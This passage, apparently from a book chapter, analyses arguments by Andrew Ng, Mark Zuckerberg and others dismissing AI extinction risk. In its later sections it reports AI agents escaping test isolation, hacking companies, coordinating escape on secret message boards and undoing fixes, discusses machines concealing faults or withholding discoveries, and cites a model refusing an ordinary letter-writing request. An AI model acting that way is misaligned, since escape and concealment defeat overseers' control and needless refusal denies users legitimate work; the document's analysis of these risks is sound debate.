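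That spring Garling interviewed Ng again and asked him for the most valid reason to worry. In the interview, *Andrew Ng* (2015), Ng answered that a computer might turn evil in hundreds of years if people invented a technology nobody had yet heard of. He admitted that he didn't know what would happen in five years. People had never set foot on Mars, he said, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?"

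In a Quora answer early in 2016, which HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng described the worry as one about "AI evil superintelligence". On 9 March, at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, he spoke of "killer robots" again. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng didn't mind others starting committees to study the subject, but did not want to sit on one. A year later he told an audience at Stanford's business school that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient". Lynch (2017) reported that he thought sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it happened at all. He also repeated his comparison with Mars, this time referring to "evil AI killer robots".

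Every version of Ng's comparison used Mars, but the danger varied. An evil machine has bad motives, a sentient one has experiences, and a killer robot may be a weapon that a soldier controls. A superintelligence, which is what Bostrom had warned about, is only a very capable machine. Ng was right that intelligence doesn't imply sentience, but Bostrom's paperclip machine needs no feelings to pursue its goal. The Quora version comes closest to Bostrom's subject, although Ng added the word "evil".

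The phrase "killer robots" also let others use Ng's remark in the debate over autonomous weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) describes an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban such weapons, then quotes Ng as somebody less concerned, in a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". But Ng's remark was about superintelligence, while the signatories were worried about weapons that armies might soon use.

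### What Ng argued and what Mars only suggests

The comparison contains four claims: that dangerous AI is very distant, that several uncertain steps must come first, that nobody knows how to work on the problem now, and that people should focus on lost jobs instead.

Ng had good evidence that the methods of 2015 were limited. He told Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a program studies many examples of inputs and their correct outputs, such as emails marked as spam or not, then predicts the output for new inputs. Ng said this was "such a narrow form of learning" that the hype about superintelligence was overblown. People also learn by discovering things in the world without labels, and the algorithms for that were rudimentary. In March 2016 he told Carey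 (2016), in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, that deep learning couldn't hold a meaningful conversation. Demonstrations looked convincing only if somebody picked out the best exchanges.

This evidence isn't enough to support Ng's "hundreds of years". On Quora he wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, but that none could predict when it would come. As with Brooks, this supports uncertainty more than a late date. Ng also told Harris that much of the progress in machine learning came from more computing power and data, which he called an unpopular opinion in academia. If he was right, some of the gaps he listed might close without a new theory of learning. Translation and conversation improved greatly over the following decade.

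The claim about uncertain steps rests mostly on the comparison with Mars. Before Mars can be overcrowded, people have to land there, settle, and multiply for generations. For AI, the steps Ng named were new learning methods, an unknown technology and sentience. It was plausible that new methods would be needed, but he gave no argument that a machine must be sentient to be dangerous, so sentience may not be a necessary step.

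In the LessWrong thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests), one commenter wrote that working on Martian overpopulation now would be truly absurd, so Ng's comparison implied that worrying about AI was ridiculous too. Another objected that AIs don't turn evil, and that the trouble comes when their programming departs from what their programmers value.

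Ng's most interesting claim, that nobody could do productive work on the problem, is also the one he supported least. He said that he himself didn't know how to do it, which carries some weight given his expertise, but he did not discuss any actual proposal for safety research and explain why it would fail. He also attributed the lack of useful work to the problem's distance, but people can do useful work on distant problems. Engineers can design stores for nuclear waste that must stay safe for thousands of years because they know roughly what could go wrong. Researchers may also have no idea where to start on a problem that is close.

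Even so, some of the people most worried about AI thought Ng had a point. One commenter in the thread had looked into the subject and still judged his statement accurate, in the usual sense of "productive". Another observed that the usual arguments about timing and evil machines did not apply to his objection that he saw no fruitful open problem. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable had the same difficulty when they tried to work out how to tame an owl. The dispute could only be settled by trying to do the work, and a number of researchers began doing so in 2015.

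### Ng's argument about jobs

Ng argued for his alternative in much more detail. He told Fusion that machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. He included creative work, though he thought computers might not be able to do it for hundreds of years. At Structure Data he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested that governments pay everyone a basic income. He doubted that the United States was ready for one, so he thought paying people to study might work better.

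At Stanford he again proposed paying the unemployed to study. He also accused his own industry of using the hype about evil AI to "whitewash" the loss of jobs. When Carey asked what he told people who feared that robots would take over, he talked mostly about jobs. On Quora he wrote that he hoped online courses would be part of the solution, and named Coursera, which he co-founded. He had a business interest in that remedy, but he added that it would not be enough.

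These are good reasons to take unemployment seriously, but they count against work on superintelligence only if that work takes resources away from dealing with unemployment. Ng wrote on Quora that fear of "evil killer AI" was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he gave no example. Bostrom had estimated that about six people were working full time on the control problem in 2014, so few resources can have been at stake. Ng's complaint is more convincing if it is about public attention, because a single sentence from Musk or Hawking could get front-page coverage that a warning about truck drivers' jobs could not.

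### Moving to Mars without air

Stuart Russell, who had co-written the warning in The Independent, answered Ng's Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He objected that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly treated the book as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing about.

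Ng's version of the Mars comparison is about overpopulation, which would be a side effect of a project that has not begun. Russell's version corrects this, since some companies were openly working towards human-level AI in 2015. Ng himself likened AI to building a rocket ship, with large models as the engine and data as the fuel, in the same spring interview in which he used the Mars comparison. Since the work was already under way, it was reasonable to ask the people doing it what others would need if it succeeded.

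But Russell also chose a convenient problem, because everyone knows that people need air and engineers know how to supply it, so it is clearly possible to prepare for the journey. Ng could say that nobody knew what the equivalent of air was for a superintelligence, because nobody knew how such a machine would work. He could add that a spam filter was not an early design for one. Russell's comparison shows that it is reckless to build towards something without thinking about the consequences, but not that thinking about them in 2015 would have produced a solution.

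Other critics pointed to the difference in speed. Mars would fill slowly, so people could see shortages coming and stop sending ships. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* argues that landing people on Mars is at best a linear process, while AI research speeds up as discoveries and commercial incentives build on one another. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Ng's comparison and warns that the apparent safety "might be illusory". It then discusses a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

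This is the best answer to the claim that there is plenty of time to figure it out. If an intelligence explosion took days or months, it would be too late to start work once the problem became pressing. The strength of this answer depends on Bostrom's case for such a fast explosion.

Ng could have drawn a reply from his own work. In the spring interview he described two ways self-driving cars might arrive. Companies might add one feature after another for 20 years, or somebody might invent the whole car and have it "on sale on Wednesday". He expected the gradual route, because machine learning was good at raising accuracy from 90% to 99% but had great trouble reaching 99.99%. If AI in general improves like that, there will be years of warning. But Ng did not make this argument about superintelligence, and self-driving cars are a poor guide to what a machine able to redesign itself would do,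 because they lack that ability.

Ng could also have borrowed an argument from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, Agar separates unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they can't. He puts unfriendly superintelligence in the first group, while accepting that some risk remains. This is a more careful reason for calm than the Mars comparison. But people who expect a problem to be solved normally expect someone to work on it.

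### What Ng has said since 2023

By 2023, warnings were coming from inside the industry. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that in an interview Ng, who had once taught Altman machine learning, called such talk vastly exaggerated.

That October, Ng explained his view in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. He described seeking out people who feared AI would cause human extinction and asking how it might happen. They mentioned a criminal using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI system wiping people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to "it could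 happen". He wrote that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that Earth's radio signals won't lead aliens to come and kill everyone. He also reported that some high school students were nervous about studying AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction.

He went further in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* in December 2023, where he estimated the risk for one scenario over the next 100 years. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, other leading systems fail to stop it, and it gains the means to kill everyone. He put the chances of these steps at less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, and multiplied them:

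1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng said that the calculation was hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, though he did believe the risk was "vanishingly small". Writing the steps down lets readers see where they disagree. Somebody who put their probabilities at 10%, 50% and 10% would get 1 in 200. The steps may also be linked. If companies train their leading systems in similar ways, a flaw that makes one go rogue could affect the others that are supposed to stop it. The chance that they fail to stop it might then be much higher than 1 in 100.

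Ng's picture of the danger had also changed. His example in the statement was an AI that people ask to reduce carbon emissions and that decides to get rid of humans. That machine is neither evil nor sentient, and it is much closer to Bostrom's than anything in the Mars versions. Ng also now had an answer to his old question about productive work. He asked Congress to fund government agencies to write out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate their probability. This modest programme would measure the danger and wouldn't by itself make AI systems safer, but in 2016 he had not wanted to sit on a committee that studied the danger.

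He told the Senate that governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. An electric motor can go into a blender, a car or a weapon, and he thought it made no more sense to regulate large AI models than powerful motors. He wanted stricter rules for applications that reach more people, and more transparency from the largest platforms. He also said big companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" and shut out competitors, especially makers of open-source software. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he added that some entrepreneurs use the danger to attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.

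Ng made the same charge throughout 2026. In August he appeared on a panel in Las Vegas with the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who was worried about AI systems that had escaped from the closed environments where companies were testing them. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but objected to the story that AI was becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". Hinton answered the suspicion about motives by pointing out that every industry would prefer not to be regulated.

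In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, in a post viewed 150 million times. Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to influence regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that people had been imitating one another and saw no sign of a coordinated campaign. Some companies may well benefit from fear, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real. Ng seemed to accept part of this in his March letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), where he wrote that he respected the honesty of people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He also used the letter to support a White House proposal for federal rules that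 would override state laws limiting AI development.

His emphasis changed most on jobs. In 2017 he had said that talk of evil AI was hiding a much more serious problem, the loss of work. In the March 2026 letter he still called job losses tragic, but he thought fears about AI and employment were overblown, partly because companies that had hired too many people were blaming AI for their layoffs. At the August panel he cited one chief executive's survey in which AI had replaced only 1.4% of the people laid off. In another interview that year, summarised by The AI Corner, he said that AI could do 30% to 40% of many jobs, which made the human part more valuable. He may be right, but this view weakens his old argument that superintelligence was a distraction from a larger and more urgent danger.

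Ng's estimates of timing have also become more specific. In March he held that AGI was decades away, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). The AI Corner reports the same estimate, along with his demanding standard for AGI. It should be able to write a doctoral thesis after the equivalent of five years' study, or learn to drive a truck through an unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice.

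Ng neither repeats nor withdraws the Mars comparison in these later statements. In 2015 he was talking about AI turning evil and gave no date for human-level AI, so it would be wrong to say that he has since cut his forecast from centuries to decades. But if he expects AGI within decades and still thinks the danger is hundreds of years away, he must expect a long gap between the two, and he has not explained why there should be one.

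## Mark Zuckerberg against Elon Musk: build first and make it safe along the way

Ng did not know how anyone could do useful work on the danger yet, but Zuckerberg was more hopeful. He expected engineers to learn how to make AI safe while building it, as they had with aircraft, and he thought holding back would lead to more deaths. He argued this during a long quarrel with Musk, and most of the quoted lines from it date from 2016 and 2017, after the first round of warnings.

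### A private dinner and a joke

On 19 November 2014, nine days after Brooks's essay, Musk came to dinner at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto. Two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives joined them. The Facebook side tried to convince Musk that he was wrong, but failed. LeCun, who ran the laboratory, remembered Musk saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous".

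The dinner became public in June 2018, when Metz described it in the New York Times. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk would discuss it in detail. LeCun's recollection shows how strongly Musk felt but not which arguments Musk heard, so the dinner is poor evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons in 2014.

Zuckerberg's best-known public answer of 2015 was a joke, made in a Facebook Q&A on 30 June. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who had a new *Terminator* film to promote, asked him how he stayed fit and whether the machines would win. TheWrap's *5 Takeaways From Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook Q&A* treats the reply, "No, the machines don't win", as a prediction. In the fuller version from Silicon UK's *Zuckerberg*, the reply comes straight after a remark that Zuckerberg's dog looks like a mop when it runs. Hawking also sent in a question, but he asked which big question in science Zuckerberg would most like to solve.

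Fortune's *Zuckerberg's plan for Facebook* (2015) reported that in the same session Zuckerberg said Facebook wanted to build systems "better than humans", by which he meant better at perception. AI came up again at a town hall on 15 September, according to the archive entry *Zuckerberg Facebook video about Facebook Townhall Q&A* (2015). He explained his reasons more fully the following year.

### Where the 2016 quotations come from

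Zuckerberg made the "fear-monger" remark in a comment under his Facebook post of 3 January 2016, which announced his personal challenge for the year. The archive entry *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Announcing the 2016 Personal Challenge* (2016) summarises the challenge as building a simple AI assistant for his home. He wanted it to control the lights and heating, recognise voices and faces, and keep an eye on his baby daughter. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making His Own Personal AI Helper* (Smith, 2016) quotes his reply to followers, in which he wrote that some people "fear-monger about how AI is a huge danger", but that this seemed far-fetched and much less likely than disasters due to disease or violence. When one follower asked him not to accidentally create Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, he answered, "I'll be careful."

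The reply compares how likely the dangers are, without giving figures, but not how bad they would be. An epidemic or a war usually leaves survivors who can rebuild. Bostrom was worried about an event that might leave no one able to rebuild. A less likely disaster can still deserve attention if it would be much worse.

Zuckerberg also thought human-level AI was a long way off. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) reported that he said at a trade fair in Barcelona that February that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works" and that most AI programs only recognised patterns. But engineers can build a working system without understanding it, and Facebook was already doing so. In April 2018 Zuckerberg told Congress that many of the company's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand". Metz quoted this as one of several signs that the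 industry was moving towards Musk's view.

Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears in an interview published in the newspaper Welt am Sonntag on 28 February 2016 (WTKR, *Mark Zuckerberg 'very concerned' about ISIS threats*, 2016). Döpfner said that Musk seriously feared AI might one day take over the human brain, and asked whether this fear was valid or hysterical. "I think it is more hysterical," Zuckerberg said, according to the exchange reproduced on the Italian blog mantellini.it (2016).

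Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* reported that Zuckerberg had characterised Musk's warnings as "hysterical". This was accurate, but it left out that Döpfner had supplied both the word and a rather lurid version of Musk's fear. Zuckerberg did use similar language himself that week, at a ceremony in Berlin where he announced a gift of computer servers to European research institutions. He said there was a responsibility not to let "hysteria" get in the way of progress that could save lives.

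Döpfner also drew two arguments out of Zuckerberg. The first was that machines by default serve the people who build them, and should go on doing so "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* explains his reasoning with chess computers, which are good at chess because people designed them to be, not because they picked up the skill by themselves. The example was already a little out of date, because a month earlier DeepMind had unveiled AlphaGo, which had learned much of its skill at Go and had beaten the European champion by five games to none.

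People did choose AlphaGo's goal, so part of the argument holds. But Bostrom's case was that people could easily choose a bad goal, for example by telling a machine to make everyone smile. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this could happen but gave no reason to think it unlikely.

Zuckerberg's other argument compared AI with aircraft. He said the debate reminded him of somebody in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. People built planes first and dealt with safety afterwards, he said, and if they had concentrated on safety first, "no one would ever have built a plane". He expected the makers of AI to work out how to make it safe as they built it.

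### The exchange of July 2017

Musk renewed his warnings in July 2017. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (quoted in Axios, 2017) and asked for regulation soon. On Sunday 23 July, a viewer asked Zuckerberg what he thought of Musk's warnings during a live question-and-answer broadcast.

Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic" and did not understand the "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He thought such talk was negative and "in some ways" even "pretty irresponsible". *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (Lui, 2017) also reported his qualification, which most people forgot, that technology can do good or harm, so "you need to be careful about how you build it".

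Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post about the good deep learning could do in health care and self-driving cars. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the post as another reply to Musk.

The two men hardly engaged with each other's arguments. Musk questioned Zuckerberg's knowledge without naming a mistake, and Zuckerberg described benefits that Musk had not denied. A few days later, Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2017) criticized some of Musk's critics for concentrating on the benefits. It argued that even a slight departure from human goals might be disastrous if a system could change itself.

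### What delay would cost

Zuckerberg's word "irresponsible" has a serious argument behind it. In the broadcast, as quoted by IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'*, he said that AI was already helping doctors to diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and that car accidents were still one of the top causes of death. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide. If self-driving cars could eventually prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay might mean something like a million more people killed. Deaths caused by delay are easier to overlook than deaths caused by a new machine. A famous person who frightens the public or the government into slowing down would then bear some responsibility for the deaths that result.

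Musk made the same argument when it suited him. By the spring of 2018, two people had died in Teslas using the company's driver-assistance software. On an earnings call, Musk scolded journalists for not writing about the deaths that the technology could prevent, which Metz found a remarkable stance for him.

The weakness of this argument is that neither self-driving cars nor software that reads medical scans needs superintelligence. A government could in principle restrict the most capable general systems and leave these alone, so the lives saved by self-driving cars are not a reason to be less cautious about superintelligence. In practice the two are harder to separate, because the same methods and chips go into both and legislators may write a rule too broadly. Fox Business pointed out to investors that the last thing Facebook needed was regulators clamping down on Messenger or its news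 feed.

Even if caution did delay the benefits, it could still be worth the price. Suppose a year's delay costs a million lives, and that superintelligence could kill all 8 billion people on Earth. Delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of that by more than:

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1/8,000

Somebody who puts the total risk at 1 in 10 million, as Ng did in his hypothetical calculation for the Senate, should refuse the delay, while somebody who puts it at 10% should accept if a year of extra work would lower it to 9.98%. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out people not yet born. The comparison also depends on people using the year well, which Ng doubted. Still, it shows that Zuckerberg had to establish that the danger was tiny or that delay would barely reduce it, and he could not do either by listing the benefits.

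### Learning from crashes

The aircraft comparison is better than it may look. Nobody in 1850 could have written useful safety rules for airliners without knowing how they would fail. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry passengers, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put the body of a Comet in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal split, and concluded that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin. Somebody might have found the fault in advance by thinking harder, but investigators found it only after the crashes. Manufacturers then designed later airliners to withstand repeated pressurisation.

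The history of flight weakens Zuckerberg's argument on one point. The Wright brothers believed that control was the main unsolved part of flying, so they worked on balance and steering with gliders before they fitted an engine. Without that work they would not have flown. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that they learned by building and testing gliders, which is roughly what he meant. But in that case working on control doesn't stop people from building things, and Bostrom's request for more than six people to work on it did not threaten progress.

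The larger difficulty is that engineers could learn from the Comet only because its failures could be investigated and contained. The crashes killed dozens of people, but others could study what went wrong, airlines could ground the rest of the fleet, and tests in a tank could expose a weak cabin. Bostrom thought that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no one alive to investigate, that people might be unable to switch the machine off, and that it might hide its faults until that failure.

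The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a possible failure of this kind, because some of them wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation before the test. It would have made no sense to build the bomb first and take care of atmospheric safety along the way.

Zuckerberg's comparison with aircraft holds for only some kinds of AI failure. If very capable machines arrive gradually, as Brooks expected, and make small mistakes along the way, people can correct each one and Zuckerberg's method may work well. The method fails if the machines improve very fast or learn to conceal what they are doing. Zuckerberg did not say why he expected the first case, and the comparison can't settle which case is right because aircraft don't improve their own designs.

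### What Musk asked for and what he did

Musk did not ask for a halt to AI development in these years, though Zuckerberg's argument that safety-first thinking would have prevented the aeroplane seems to be aimed at somebody who did. In 2014 Musk wanted "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, and in July 2017 he asked governments to act quickly. He also gave $10 million for research in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and other existential risks. Regulation could have slowed Facebook down, so Zuckerberg had a reason to object, but Musk was asking for less than the aeroplane comparison implied.

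Musk was also building AI. A few weeks after the dinner, he called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In late 2015 he helped found OpenAI, a lab that, according to Metz, explicitly aimed to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. In January 2017 he sat on a panel at an AI conference in Asilomar, California, where the speakers took turns saying whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone said yes until Musk said no, and the audience laughed. He later told them that humanity was heading for "either superintelligence or civilization ending". When asked how people could live alongside such machines, he proposed connecting brains to computers. Within months he had announced Neuralink, a $100 million company that would try to do this.

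Musk continued to warn about AI. In December 2020, in his own interview with Döpfner, he asked who was using AI and "who controls it" (Choi, 2020, *Elon Musk makes clear his stance on self-driving cars*). By then he had left OpenAI's board. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. That July he announced xAI, a company that would compete with those laboratories.

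In Musk's defense, he may have reasoned that somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway, and that it had better be somebody who was afraid of it. But each new laboratory adds a competitor, and competition leaves everyone less time for the precautions he wanted. He ended up close to the policy Zuckerberg had recommended in 2016, which was to build the technology and work on safety along the way, though his conduct is very little evidence about whether the danger is real.

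Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz in 2018 that he thought Zuckerberg's and Musk's views were both extreme. He agreed with Zuckerberg that the threat had not arrived. Unlike Zuckerberg, he concluded that researchers should use the "downtime" to prepare for the decades ahead, when things would get serious.

### Meta sets out to build it

Zuckerberg's company, renamed Meta in 2021, later adopted the aim he had once thought too remote to worry about. In January 2024 he said that Meta would develop general intelligence and make it "as widely available as we responsibly can". Some AI experts were alarmed, and the New York Post ran the headline *Mark Zuckerberg blasted as 'irresponsible' over plans to make advanced AI*, applying to him a word he had once used himself. In July 2025 he made "personal superintelligence", a superintelligent assistant for each individual, the company's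 goal.

By September 2025, Zuckerberg was also worried about delay for commercial reasons. He said on a podcast that month that it would be "unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", by which he meant building too slowly. Smith (2025) reported the remark in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*.

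Zuckerberg wrote in a Wall Street Journal article that people would be using superintelligence within the next few years, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*. He makes the same forecast in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay he published on 10 August 2026.

In the essay, Zuckerberg still finds the talk of "doom" surprising, though it now comes from his competitors, and he reasonably asks why anyone who believed that AI would destroy most jobs would rush to build it. But he no longer calls the danger far-fetched. His concerns now include making sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence, "so it serves rather than endangers us", which he had treated as the default in 2016.

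His main fear is that only one company, government or machine will have superintelligence. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific dangers others were discussing. His remedy is to give everyone superintelligence. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. A single owner of superhuman hacking software could break into almost anything, but if everybody had it, they would use it to repair their own systems.

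The lawyers are a good illustration because both sides in a lawsuit have much the same task, but other contests are lopsided. Someone who releases a new disease needs to succeed only once, while everyone else has to detect it, make a vaccine and distribute it in time. Zuckerberg treats biological weapons with more humility than the other risks because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. He would put controls on physical materials and speed up the approval of cures. He would also adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, which is the same argument he makes about aircraft.

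### The essay on losing control

Near the end, Zuckerberg turns to existential risk and asks how humanity can keep power over AI itself. He rejects what he calls the conventional answer, taking enough time to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He argues that people want different things, so no single machine could be benevolent to all of them. In his view, alignment should mean that each agent pursues the goals of the person it works for. He gives the example of a leading model that refused to help write a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised tests were unethical.

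Zuckerberg is right that people disagree about tests and much else, but they disagree far less about whether they want to stay alive. A machine that killed them to make paperclips would violate a value most of them share. Its makers need a reliable way to give a machine goals before anyone can decide whose goals it should have. Zuckerberg's plan for billions of agents requires this as much as the single-agent plan he rejects.

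He argues that market pressure will lead companies to manage it, because people won't hand their private affairs to agents they don't trust. If billions of people are using such agents and scrutinising them, he reasons, the makers "will have solved alignment". This confuses trust with trustworthiness. Although customers can tell whether an agent books the right flight, they can't easily tell how it would act if it no longer needed their approval, which is the difficulty behind Bostrom's treacherous turn. One would therefore expect billions of satisfied users whether or not the makers had solved alignment.

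Zuckerberg is most candid about machines that improve themselves. He thinks any laboratory that does not let its AI use a substantial amount of computing power for this will fall behind. He also says a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of electricity, and could then outweigh everybody else combined. He is describing something close to Bostrom's intelligence explosion, and he is spending billions on the computers for it.

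As a safeguard, he wants Meta and other companies to keep the "significant majority" of computing power working on goals that people set. His own figure shows why a majority may not be enough. Suppose a self-improving system runs on a tenth of the world's computing power and becomes 100 times as efficient while the rest stays as it was. Its share of effective computing power is then:

(0.1 × 100) ÷ (0.1 × 100 + 0.9) ≈ 92%

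Even if it started with only a hundredth of the computing power, it would still have about half. Directing most of the computing power protects people only if they get the same improvements quickly. Zuckerberg writes elsewhere in the essay that companies copy one another's innovations within months, which would help. But people must first extract the discoveries from the self-improving system and check that they are safe to use, and a system that aimed to avoid competition would have reason to withhold them.

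He accepts that such a system would be "directing and advancing its own goals", but does not consider that harmful in itself, as long as the overall balance of power favours people. He wants laboratories to watch its objectives carefully and, if they see any sign of harmful behaviour, to "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He does not say what they would do if the system hid the signs, or if one laboratory chose not to coordinate because stopping would put it behind.

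The essay contains some precautions that his 2016 remarks lacked. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and review whether each release meets them. He would give the government access to models while they are still in training, so that it could strengthen important computer systems in advance. He also warns that keeping powerful models inside a laboratory is the most dangerous course, because nothing outside could check them. But he objects to slowing releases "even by a month", since that could let foreign competitors get ahead. In 2017 he had argued that delay would mean more deaths from accidents and disease, and by 2026 he also argued that it could weaken American leadership.

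### How critics answered the essay

The essay drew a sharp reaction, partly because AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think that it or anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called for governments to arrange a pause. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, also quoted Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group. Lane agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open-source AI but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed.

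Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* was the most detailed criticism. Its author, Casey Newton, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals. Newton thought that Zuckerberg had turned a question about controlling machines into one about sharing out power, and that his proposals on data centres, training data and open models closely matched Meta's interests. He also found no explanation of how the plan would deal with a harm we "can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The same objection applied to Zuckerberg's aircraft example ten years earlier. Meta's own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who had signed a statement in July asking the US government to prepare a way of slowing development.

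The hacking incidents offer a small test of learning from crashes. Zuckerberg mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was encouraged that defenders had used openly available models to repair the damage. The attacker was an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test environment. OpenAI did learn from the attack, and it tightened the isolation of its tests, extended its monitoring and slowed the release of its next model, Astra. But Platformer also reports that the agents undid one of OpenAI's fixes, a problem that the engineers who studied the Comet never faced. The agents had coordinated their escape on secret message boards, and when OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents set them up again.

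## What other AI researchers thought

Brooks, Ng and Zuckerberg were three people in a field of thousands, but much of their authority came from the impression that they spoke for it. Brooks had traced the alarm to prominent people "in tech but not AI". Fusion's interviewer similarly contrasted Ng with people like Musk and Hawking who were "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". If nobody who understood AI was worried, readers without technical training had good reason not to worry either.

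### Were the worried people outsiders?

In the week of Gates's Reddit session, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted Gates, Musk and Hawking with "genuine A.I. researchers", who supposedly had no fear of superintelligence creeping up on them. It cited the deep-learning pioneers LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the two founders of Vicarious, a start-up backed by both Musk and Zuckerberg. In May, the writer Ramez Naam asked four computer scientists about such fears. One of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, thought it unrealistic to predict computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", as Polhemus (2015) reported in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*.

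The charge was true of Hawking, Musk and Gates, and Bostrom was a philosopher. But Russell had co-written both the warning in The Independent and a textbook that 1,200 universities used. That figure comes from Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam that same month with a list of his own. It has ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Alexander admitted only highly cited professors and respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". (The singularity is a popular name for the moment when self-improving machines leave people behind.)

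David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, had called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, said such machines "will not be under our control".

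Alexander's list is good evidence that respected researchers took superintelligence seriously, but weaker evidence of how many feared it, because the "and/or" in his rule let him include people who weren't worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed them as our heirs.

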